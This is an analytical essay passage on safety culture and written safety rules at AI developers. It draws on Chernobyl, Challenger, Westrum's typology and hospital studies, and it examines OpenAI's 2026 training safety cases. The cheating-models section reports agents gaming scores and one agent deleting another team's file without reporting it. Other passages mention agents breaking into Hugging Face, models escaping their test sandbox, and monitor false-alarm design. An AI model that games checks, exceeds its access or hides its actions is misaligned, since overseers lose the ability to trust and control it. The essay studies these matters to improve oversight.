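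The February decision also looks worse under Rasmussen's model than on Anthropic's own terms. A commitment made in advance is a boundary that everyone can see. Without it, the company must decide whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping, and drift is hardest to resist then. Anthropic could reply that a promise it expected to break would have given the public false comfort, and that an honest policy is better than a strict one nobody would follow. That reply is reasonable, but by making it Anthropic would concede that the pressure is very strong.

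Several developers could instead slow down together. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September 2026, though agreement might be difficult. Emery and Trist argued that organizations in a turbulent field cannot steady it by acting separately, and that they need shared values and some lasting form of cooperation. Each company in a joint pause would also need a way to check that the others had stopped. Outsiders cannot currently tell why OpenAI stopped, and a rival would want to know much more than that before deciding whether to halt its own training.

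## What safety culture is and how it can be measured

Outsiders could not check why OpenAI stopped its training runs, and they find it just as hard to judge how seriously any AI developer's staff take safety on an ordinary day. The nuclear industry has worked on this problem since the Chernobyl accident, with mixed results.

### The definition that came out of Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. It used the term again in 1988, but left its meaning open and gave little guidance on how to assess it. In 1991, INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety at nuclear plants "an overriding priority", so that safety issues get "the attention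 warranted by their significance".

INSAG divided safety culture into a framework, for which managers are responsible, and the way staff at all levels respond to it. The framework includes a written policy that puts safety above production and project schedules, and enough experienced staff to do the work without undue haste. Attitudes are harder to observe, so INSAG proposed looking for visible signs of them. It expected every organization to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of detailed questions, including some specifically for research and design organizations. INSAG intended the questions as an aid to self-examination and did not want them used as a yes-or-no checklist.

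For an AI developer, the hard part of the definition is "warranted by their significance", because somebody has to know how significant an issue is. If two teams find the same odd behavior in a model but disagree about how dangerous it is, one might spend a week on it and the other an afternoon, and both could sincerely claim to have given it the attention it deserved.

Other industries adopted the term and defined it more loosely. *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists definitions that include "a safety ethic" and "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal definition exists. Nuclear specialists are closer to a common method. According to *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture* (2018), their models for assessing safety culture have become international standards. Standard models make assessments easier to compare, but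 researchers still have to show that plants with better scores have fewer accidents.

### Climate, compliance and luck

Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about the priority their organization gives to safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980 in a questionnaire study of twenty factories. Researchers often use climate as a measure of culture because a survey is much cheaper than months of watching people work. But scores may jump after a frightening incident or a good speech by the chief executive, even though everyone goes on working as before.

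Compliance means following the rules, but INSAG insisted that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The hypothetical evaluator ticked "below threshold" because the model had helped with a cyberattack in only eight percent of attempts. The evaluator had complied fully, and the release went ahead.

A good accident record is close to useless as a measure of safety culture when the accidents are rare disasters. If one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 10% chance, their chances of getting through five years without one are 95% and 59%. The first developer is therefore only 1.6 times as likely to have a clean five-year record, although its yearly risk is a tenth as large. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the general point that, although a disaster proves something failed, the absence of disasters does not prove that nothing was wrong.

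### Westrum's three cultures

In *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations by how information moves through them, especially how they treat people who bring bad news. He thought leaders shape this through what they care about and reward, because their staff quickly learn what is safe to tell them.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
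|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' main concern | Their own power | Rules and departmental territory | The organization's mission |
| People who bring bad news | Leaders punish them | Colleagues neglect them | Managers train people to do it |
| Responsibility | People avoid it | Each department keeps to its own | People share it |
| After a failure | Leaders find a scapegoat | Officials decide who broke the rules | People look for the causes |
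| New ideas | Leaders crush them | Departments treat them as a problem | People try them out |

Westrum's term "bureaucratic" describes how an organization treats information, while "mechanistic" describes how it arranges jobs, rules and authority. The two probably often occur together, since people with narrow jobs have a reason to treat a problem as someone else's. But the system through which American pilots report their own mistakes is mechanistic in structure and generative in Westrum's sense. It has a standard form, a deadline and fixed conditions under which the regulator waives penalties, and these rules exist to get bad news to people who can use it.

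Organic organizations can also be pathological. A startup may have no rulebook or job titles, but its founder may stop inviting people to meetings after they question a launch. A new employee could not tell this from the startup's structure.

An organization's formal risk controls can also find a problem without the organization acting on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run on its deposits destroyed it. The paper also mentions that Meta's chief operating officer named her personal conference room "Only Good News", a smaller sign of how leaders can discourage bad news.

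Westrum's typology is unusual in this field because researchers have measured it in software organizations. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) draws on more than 23,000 survey responses, in which people rated statements about their team, such as that it treated failure as a reason for inquiry. Teams with more generative answers also reported delivering software faster and more reliably. Software organizations are more like AI developers than nuclear plants are, but the respondents described both their culture and their results, and reliable software can still do harm.

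### What the surveys predict

Two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies, bring together much of the statistical evidence on safety climate. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, combined 90 studies. It distinguished one worker's view of the climate from group climate, the view shared across a team or organization. Both correlated at roughly 0.5 with safe behavior, such as following procedures and taking part in safety activities.

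Group climate had a correlation of about −0.4 with accidents and injuries, the strongest of any factor in the analysis, while an individual's own view had a correlation nearer −0.15. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in injuries that each measure accounts for, which is about 16% for group climate and 2% for individual views. If the same holds at AI developers, one unhappy employee's opinion is weak evidence about safety, much weaker than the shared opinion of a whole evaluation team.

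*Safety at Work* (2011), by Jennifer Nahrgang, Frederick Morgeson and David Hofmann, pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 people to study how working conditions affect safety. Burnout was associated with hazards and complicated work, and burned-out people worked less safely. People with knowledge, autonomy and a supportive environment tended to be more engaged, and engagement was associated with safer work. The supportive environment, which included safety climate, leadership and help from colleagues, mattered in every industry compared, while the most harmful demands differed between industries. The differences in demands are somewhat consistent with contingency theory, but the result for supportive environments suggests that support from managers and colleagues is worth having in any kind of organization.

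There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI. Many of the studies asked the same workers about both the climate and their own behavior. Workers who like the company, or fear that a manager will see their answers, may answer both sets of questions too favorably, which inflates the correlation. Injury counts from company records avoid some of this bias, but a company where people are afraid to report injuries will also have a low count.

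An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005. The independent panel that investigated BP's American refineries found that the company had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But the injuries were mostly routine ones such as falls, cuts and strains, which have different causes from explosions. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by tracking how often its chatbot insults users and treating a falling rate as evidence that its models will not carry out cyberattacks.

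The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to say that their employer neglects safety. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Some of the correlation that Christian and colleagues found therefore probably arises because accidents change people's opinions, so we can't use it to calculate how many accidents an organization would prevent by raising its survey score.

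The surveys provide decent evidence that a group's beliefs about its managers' priorities correlate with how its members behave. This probably applies to AI evaluators too. Extending it to a catastrophe, which no AI developer has yet had, is a much bigger leap, and surveys of construction workers or nurses cannot settle whether it applies there.

### What the word "culture" can hide

Frank Guldenmund reviewed the field in *The Nature of Safety Culture* (2000) and found little agreement on what researchers were measuring. He used Edgar Schein's model, which divides organizational culture into three layers: things a visitor can see, values that people profess, and assumptions so familiar that people no longer notice them. Questionnaires mostly measure the professed values. Staff at an AI developer might sincerely say in a survey that safety comes first, while also taking for granted that launches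 will not be delayed. The survey would miss that assumption unless its designer already suspected it and asked about it.

Schein (2014), in a paper for an IAEA meeting, gave an example from hospitals of a safety problem caused by poor design rather than by attitudes. Doctors were not washing their hands often enough, and neither persuasion nor rules had fixed it. When groups of doctors were sincerely asked why, they said that washing was inconvenient and took too much time. Hospitals then installed the hand-cleaning dispensers that now hang on their walls. A survey would probably have found that the doctors already valued hygiene, and a campaign to make them value it more would not have helped.

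In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey argues that people who talk about safety culture usually reduce it to the attitudes and behavior of individuals, often those with the least authority, and leave out conflicts of interest and differences in power. A developer could send every evaluator on a course about speaking up while its founder continued to decide every launch alone. After an accident, the company could then blame an evaluator for staying silent.

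*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., July 2026) argues that culture grows out of an organization's history and power struggles. It builds on Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but someone with enough authority still has to take them.

Their discussion of official critics illustrates the problem. A company worried about groupthink might appoint someone to argue against each release. Experiments have found that such devil's advocates have limited effects when others know the dissent is an exercise. The critic may also lack access to information, protection from retaliation or influence over the decision. In that case the company appears to scrutinize its releases but faces the same risks. Its managers may sincerely believe that creating the job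 solved the problem.

The critics are right that asking staff to care more is a poor remedy when the problem is who decides or how the work is set up. That doesn't mean culture can't be changed on purpose. *Unsafe at any AUC* itself cites evidence that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people get past rank and rigid roles, for example so that a junior pilot can override a senior one. Such training changes what the junior person can do. For AI developers, then, a claim about culture is most useful when it also states who raised a concern and what that person had the power to stop.

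### Grading developers by their documents

Nobody has published a safety climate survey that covers the main AI developers, so outside raters have mostly graded what the companies write. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' plans for managing catastrophic risk. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. SaferAI scored risk culture on what leaders say about risk, how the company makes its staff aware of risk, and whether people can safely speak up.

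The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest for building awareness, at 75%. It had promised regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers would describe early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50%, mainly for mandatory information security training, which is a rather narrow part of safety culture.

Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 both scored 90% on speaking up. Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to let them take complaints about that officer to the board. It said it would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't include a promise not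 to retaliate. Most of the other companies scored 10% or less.

SaferAI could not judge whether a promised process would work well, and companies do not always keep their promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework. G42's score may still be accurate, but the company likely knew what SaferAI was looking for.

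Legislation may make the text less informative. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This gives them a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer promises or word them too loosely for anyone to show a violation. If companies make fewer or looser promises, their scores could fall even though their practices have not changed.

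The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes a broader AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give companies letter grades. The index covers six areas, including current harms and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI each received. The Institute also sends companies a questionnaire, but its experts rely largely on public documents and on what companies say about themselves.

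The two ratings can give different impressions of the same company. The July 2025 edition of the index found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after press reports about its restrictive agreements with departing staff. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so that policy did not raise OpenAI's score. SaferAI also put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the index put Google DeepMind ahead, partly because its experts also considered safety research and model cards. Neither rating shows how evaluators at Meta or Google DeepMind fare when they object to a launch.

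### Cheating models

A model's behavior seems like stronger evidence than a company's promises. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

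The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures from a 2026 report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
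| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer evidently matters. This does not show that those companies' structure or culture produced the low rates. Google DeepMind's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and this gap of 54.8 percentage points is larger than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Because the same organization produced both the best and worst of these models, its structure cannot explain most of the difference between those two models.

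Flash belongs to an earlier generation of models, and Google may have reorganized or learned something in between. That explanation is much less plausible for Hydrogen and Neon, because Gray Swan dates them six days apart in November 2026 and no large company changes its culture in six days. Neon cheated less than half as often as Hydrogen, and differences in size and training are far more likely causes. Chance may also contribute, because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

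OpenAI's models had the lowest cheating rates in December, but its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The December table alone would therefore give a reader far too favorable a view of the company's safety record that year.

Gray Swan designed its test to compare models, and it is useful for that. To learn about Google DeepMind's safety culture, an outsider would need to know what the staff had measured before they released Flash. If they knew it cheated in most runs of a similar test, the reasons for releasing it anyway would reveal a great deal about that culture. If they had not checked, that would point to a different weakness.

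### Better data

The best starting point would be an anonymous climate survey, run by an outside body at several developers, with the same questions for evaluators, engineers and managers. There are too few developers for comparisons between them to reveal much. In a sample of twelve, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so researchers would probably miss a real correlation of 0.4, about the size that Christian and colleagues found for group climate and injuries. Detecting it reliably would take nearly fifty developers. But a large developer has dozens of teams, which researchers could compare and follow over time. Surveying each team before and after a major launch would also help to show whether poor climate comes before trouble or follows it.

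Measuring safety culture requires records of behavior as well as surveys. For each safety concern, a developer could record when someone raised it, how senior that person was, who answered, and whether the release date moved. Auditors could check a sample of these records against messages sent at the time and interview the people involved. If staff raised forty concerns and no release date moved, the concerns might all have been false alarms, but an auditor would want to read a few to check.

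Google's practice of site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running, offers a model for measuring safety culture. Each service has an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. A service that promises to work 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a thirty-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team is expected to delay new features. Leaders can often overrule the delay, but *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that Google's engineers deliberately made this difficult and require a written review afterwards. Every override therefore leaves evidence of what leaders chose when reliability conflicted with a launch. The analogy is limited because customers notice an outage within minutes and leave, while a dangerous capability may not hurt the company for years.

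Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common than disasters and so give researchers more data. But if reports of near misses double in a year, the developer may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report. Drills can help researchers distinguish between these explanations. An outside team could plant a known fault in a test model at several developers, without telling the evaluators, and record how many evaluators found it, how many reported it, and how long the report took to reach someone who could stop a release. Developers would have to agree to this in advance, and those with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

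## Formalization: when written rules and required reviews help safety

Much of the case for formalization is that it lets people settle questions before a deadline is near. Google's error budget, for example, is a rule that people agree on while nobody is in a hurry. Written rules also preserve lessons after the people who learned them have left, and make it more likely that two teams will handle the same problem the same way.

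Clear rules can also protect people who raise concerns. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that its policies had been "developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, and that the three had followed the norms at the time. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month could get people dismissed the next, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed. CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that OpenAI defended the dismissals. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a clear written rule on working with outside investigators would have made the dispute much easier to settle.

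Two arguments against rules are that every required signature takes time and that rules can fail to match the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, applied its risk assessments to models the company had deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Two months later, the serious trouble came from models that were still being tested. That October, the UK AI Security Institute made the same point about the whole industry in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warning that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk because risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

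False assurance is probably the worst of these problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people aboard died. The fleet had a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the finished document made the fleet look better understood than it was.

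### Following procedure into disaster

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, and hot gas had escaped. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, draws on NASA's archives and on interviews, and concludes that the managers and engineers had mostly followed the rules. Many people had blamed managers for breaking the rules to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan began with much the same suspicion.

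Engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights. Each time, they analyzed the damage, decided that the joint still had enough margin, and recorded that judgment in the formal review before the next flight. When NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, managers issued waivers so that flights could continue. A waiver was an official procedure with its own paperwork, though outsiders later took the waivers for rule-breaking. Each flaw that people accepted became the standard for judging the next one, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues later borrowed the phrase for AI. Twenty-four shuttle flights had come back safely after such reviews, so hardly anyone at NASA had an obvious reason to distrust the reviews.

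On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Their evidence was weak by NASA's usual standards. They had seen the worst damage after that flight, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and they could not calculate how much worse a colder joint would be. NASA's managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers reversed the advice and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

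NASA's requirement that engineers support their arguments with numerical data usually helped, because it kept guesswork out of flight reviews. On the night before the Challenger launch, the requirement led managers to discount the only warning they had. The engineers also felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, although reviews normally required people to show that a flight was safe.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier OpenAI safety policy, argues that a veto would have prevented the launch, since the engineers could only advise. It adds that leaders can easily ignore a veto if they never meant it seriously. But Thiokol already had something close to a veto, because a NASA manager said on the call that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's managers held this power and gave it up, while the most worried engineers had no vote in the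 final decision. A veto would have helped only if one of those engineers had held it personally.

### Enabling and coercive rules

NASA had plenty of rules, but their number was hardly the problem. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) argues that researchers had paid too much attention to how much formalization an organization has and too little to what kind. Some studies of employees' attitudes linked written procedures to stress and a feeling of powerlessness, while others found that procedures relieved people by making their jobs clear. The paper explains this conflict by distinguishing enabling formalization, which helps people master their tasks, from coercive formalization, which managers use to extract effort and compliance from people they don't trust.

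Adler and Borys take their model from the design of machines. In the 1970s, Xerox photocopiers became so complicated that users walked away from paper jams. Xerox had long hoped to build a copier that required no intelligence to use, but it eventually redesigned its copiers so that users could see what had gone wrong and fix it. Adler and Borys apply four features of this kind of design to procedures.

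*Repair* is how far workers can fix problems and improve the procedure themselves. At one company, engineers wrote the quality procedures and made workers sign them like contracts, and the workers quietly found ways around them. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, workers and supervisors wrote very detailed standards together. If a worker deviated from a standard, they either trained the worker or revised the standard. An AI evaluator who discovers that a required test no longer works should be able to get it changed quickly.

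*Internal transparency* means that people can see the reasons for a procedure and how well they are doing at it. One company's manual for product developers contained each blank form along with the best completed example of it, and design teams competed to have theirs included. If the form at the hypothetical mechanistic developer had included a note that the ten percent threshold was meant for behavior the developer already understood, the evaluator who ticked "below threshold" could have seen that it didn't apply to something new.

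*Global transparency* means that people can see how their task fits into the whole. In many companies, an employee who submits a suggestion doesn't know who will judge it, by what criteria or when. NUMMI explained all this to its workers. At an AI developer, an evaluator who files a report could look up who has it and who will decide on it.

*Flexibility* is how much a procedure leaves to judgment. Engineers at another company were secretly skipping steps in the procedure for changing a design when they were short of time. A task force found that some steps were unnecessary for some changes, and it replaced the single procedure with four, along with guidance on choosing between them. An AI developer might similarly have one procedure for a small update and a longer one for a model with new abilities.

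The distinction also changes the mechanistic-organic scale. Adler and Borys classify organizations by both the type and the degree of their formalization, which produces four kinds.

| | Enabling | Coercive |
|---|---|---|
| Few written rules | Organic | Autocratic |
| Many written rules | Enabling bureaucracy | Mechanistic |

In this scheme, a startup whose founder approves every launch verbally is autocratic. An AI developer with many written rules could be an enabling bureaucracy if its staff helped write the rules and could change them.

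The theory is limited in an important way as a guide to safety because it explains how employees feel about rules, and people can resent a rule that keeps them alive. Adler and Borys also say that enabling rules depend on employees sharing the organization's goals. Everyone at an AI developer may want a release to be both safe and on time, but those goals conflict when rules matter most.

A rule can also change from enabling to coercive after people start using it. One company built a tracking system to make its engineering changes easier to follow. Within months, under pressure to speed up, managers were using it to push their own engineers and disparage rival departments, until a senior manager insisted that such procedures be "used as tools, not weapons". Adler's later work *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* treats bureaucracy as both enabling and coercive. That seems to describe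 safety rules better than sorting them into one type or the other, because many exist both to guide people and to restrain them.

### Who should write a safety rule

Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research on safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013) and found that it rests on two models. In model 1, experts work out the safest method in advance and managers impose it. On this view, workers are fallible and violations are faults to eliminate. In model 2, rules come from the experience of the people doing the work, who need the skill to adapt them to each situation. A violation may be a sign that the rule is wrong.

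Both models have weaknesses. The experts in model 1 cannot foresee every situation, and they may never hear how people really work. Model 2 relies on experience that newcomers lack, and outsiders find it hard to check whether an adaptation was skillful or merely convenient. Hale and Borys therefore recommend managing rules as a continuing process in which the people who use a rule help write it, managers watch how it works in practice, and someone is responsible for handling exceptions and revising or removing the rule.

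Hale's earlier scheme, which sorts rules by how closely they direct behavior, is useful for AI. A goal rule sets an outcome, such as keeping the probability of a model's escape below some level. A process rule sets how people must reach a decision, for example by having three reviewers examine the evidence. An action rule requires a specific action, such as disconnecting a training cluster from the internet. Action rules are the easiest to audit but go out of date soonest. A developer may be able to write only a process rule for a danger nobody understands yet.

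### Hospitals, software teams and clutter

Some of the best evidence on how detailed safety rules should be comes from hospitals. For *Safety Climate in Health Care Organizations* (2005), Tal Katz-Navon, Eitan Naveh and Zvi Stern surveyed about 600 staff in more than forty hospital units. They compared how detailed staff thought the safety procedures were with the number of treatment errors in each unit. Errors fell as procedures became more detailed, up to a point, and then rose again. This resembles the formula for fit, in which performance peaks at a middle value.

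The rising half of the curve has at least two explanations. Staff may lose time and attention to excessive detail, or managers may write more procedures for units that already make many mistakes. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between them. Error counts, like injury counts, depend on what people report.

The same three researchers found in *Treatment Errors in Healthcare* (2005) that procedures staff considered suitable were associated with fewer errors only where managers also practiced safety themselves and the unit gave safety high priority. If this applies to AI, a good release procedure will do little to improve safety at a company whose leaders visibly treat the procedure as a nuisance.

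Software development offers evidence closer to AI. DORA, a research program that now belongs to Google, has surveyed software teams about how they approve changes to live systems. *Accelerate* reports that approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change board, was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures. It had no correlation with the change failure rate, the share of changes that damage the service and need fixing. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no measurable association with performance. Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better.

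DORA's 2019 survey of about a thousand people gave a similar result. Respondents whose organizations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group for software delivery performance, and the researchers again found no sign that such approval reduced failures. But respondents who said their change process was clear were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. Peer review can be a written requirement, so these surveys are evidence against distant reviewers more than against rules. Someone who reviews forty changes in an afternoon is unlikely to understand any of them as well as a teammate would.

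Outside approval may still be useful to AI developers. DORA's respondents rated their own organizations, and companies may impose approval boards because of earlier failures. Most failures in these surveys are also reversible. If an update breaks a shopping site, engineers can restore the old version within minutes, whereas nobody can recall published model weights. A week's delay is excessive for preventing a brief outage but well worth it to prevent an irreversible mistake.

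Rules also accumulate, and some become what Drew Rae and colleagues call safety clutter. Their 2018 paper, *Safety clutter*, defines it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety without making the work any safer. Clutter may come from duplication, as when two forms collect the same information; from generalization, when a rule made for dangerous work spreads to harmless work; or from over-specification, when a rule gives more detail than the task needs. It persists because forms are easy to add after an incident and hard to remove. Anyone who proposes removing a form seems to care less about safety, and nobody can prove that the form will never prevent an accident.

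The paper gives a useful way to classify clutter and explain its growth, but it doesn't measure how many accidents clutter causes. Some AI developers probably have the opposite problem, too few written rules. Even so, a developer could guard against clutter with little effort by recording how often each required review changes a decision. If a review changes nothing one hundred times in a row, it may be clutter, or the reviewers may not be free to object, and the developer should find out which.

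### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, during its second pause that year and after a summer of security incidents, OpenAI published guidelines for reviewing the training of its most advanced models. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI applied the idea to training. It wanted structured safety documents before anyone started or continued a frontier reinforcement learning run, when the model might be months from release.

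Most of this was still a goal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and the list as "initial guidelines", with a framework still to come. The Chinese financial journalist Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that OpenAI was already applying the recommendations and expected them to change over the following weeks. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases, along with a required review before a model moved from research to use by staff and then to release.

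The training team must explain in a written case how it will keep the model aligned, contained and monitored. Among other requirements, Bu says the team must review its training data for faulty tasks that a model could score well on by cheating, track whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect at once.

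This does well on internal transparency, because a critic can challenge specific points in an explanation of why a sandbox will hold, but not in a ticked box. Global transparency is also fairly good, because the company's Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), staff should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading other models, and undo the effects. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as it should have been on the eve of the *Challenger* launch.

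Perhaps no one can make the argument yet. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. He doubts that these methods will carry over to advanced AI until researchers solve hard scientific problems. OpenAI's models illustrated the difficulty over the summer when they broke out of the environment in which the company had meant to test them.

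Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because companies are under so much pressure to continue, he expects them to carry on as before with a "stamp of approval". He also objects that safety cases usually block only deployment, which may be too late. That objection applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which apply during training. His main point is much harder to answer, and the Nimrod inquiry supports it. A safety case is worth requiring only if the team can write "we don't know" in it and have the run stopped for that reason.

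Someone else then looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, an independent assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. This gives the team a chance to fix problems before they cause harm. It also avoids some weaknesses of a devil's advocate, because the critic has the full argument and is entitled to an answer. But the report cannot stop the training run by itself, and a critic who expects to suffer for writing it will write a mild one. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had co-led the company's safety case program. Korbak et al. say the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, that fear could weaken the dissent reports, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

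**The individual veto.** The case goes to several senior people, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can refuse the run. A veto is not especially enabling by Adler and Borys's criteria, because it gives the training team no help and leaves no flexibility once someone has used it. If reviewers had to give written reasons, the team would at least know what to fix. But a veto is meant as a barrier, so it has to hold under pressure. The theory of enabling rules is an incomplete guide to safety here.

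Three vetoes give more protection when the reviewers judge independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each would recognize a dangerous run half the time. If they judged independently, at least one would stop it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. If all three relied on the same document and missed the same flaw, the figure would stay near 50%. Vetoes also stop safe runs. If each reviewer independently refused one safe run in ten, together they would refuse 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and colleagues would soon press them to object less. The reviewers are also executives, like the Thiokol managers who changed the recommendation, so an engineer who is sure that a run is dangerous still has to convince one of them.

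**Automatic suspension.** Under the rules OpenAI described in August, which were already in force, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerted the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish conclusively within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm, the company expected them to pause the activity. Under the September guideline, the affected run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

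The two rules work best together. Acknowledging an alert takes one click and does not resolve it, so under the September rule alone, a dangerous run could continue while a tired engineer looked into it. The August rule requires an answer but relies on people to stop the work. By November OpenAI had another automatic stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training work halted automatically if monitoring found that a model had reached the internet, and that the company had set up a central power to halt work.

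An automatic stop is deliberately inflexible, but it leaves staff some time for repair before it takes effect. False alarms are the main threat to it. Bu reports that OpenAI wants monitors that miss very few cases of known misbehavior, and such monitors tend to flag innocent behavior as well. If ten of 100,000 daily agent sessions involved real misbehavior, a monitor that caught all ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would send staff about 1,000 false alarms a day, and many would learn to acknowledge alerts without reading them. OpenAI's monitoring has several stages, partly to filter out false alarms, so the real ratio may be far better. The company could make the rule more enabling by telling staff after each alert what the model had done and whether the alarm was real.

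**Performance reviews.** The senior people in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Of the five steps, this one could most easily become coercive. A manager who could lose a bonus over an incident has a reason to define incidents narrowly. The wording Bu reports is better than a simple penalty for incidents, because it covers how leaders respond to an incident, not just whether one occurs. A manager who finds a problem early, reports it and stops the run should get a good review. Outsiders would need to see actual reviews to judge whether this happens at OpenAI.

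### The conditions under which rules help

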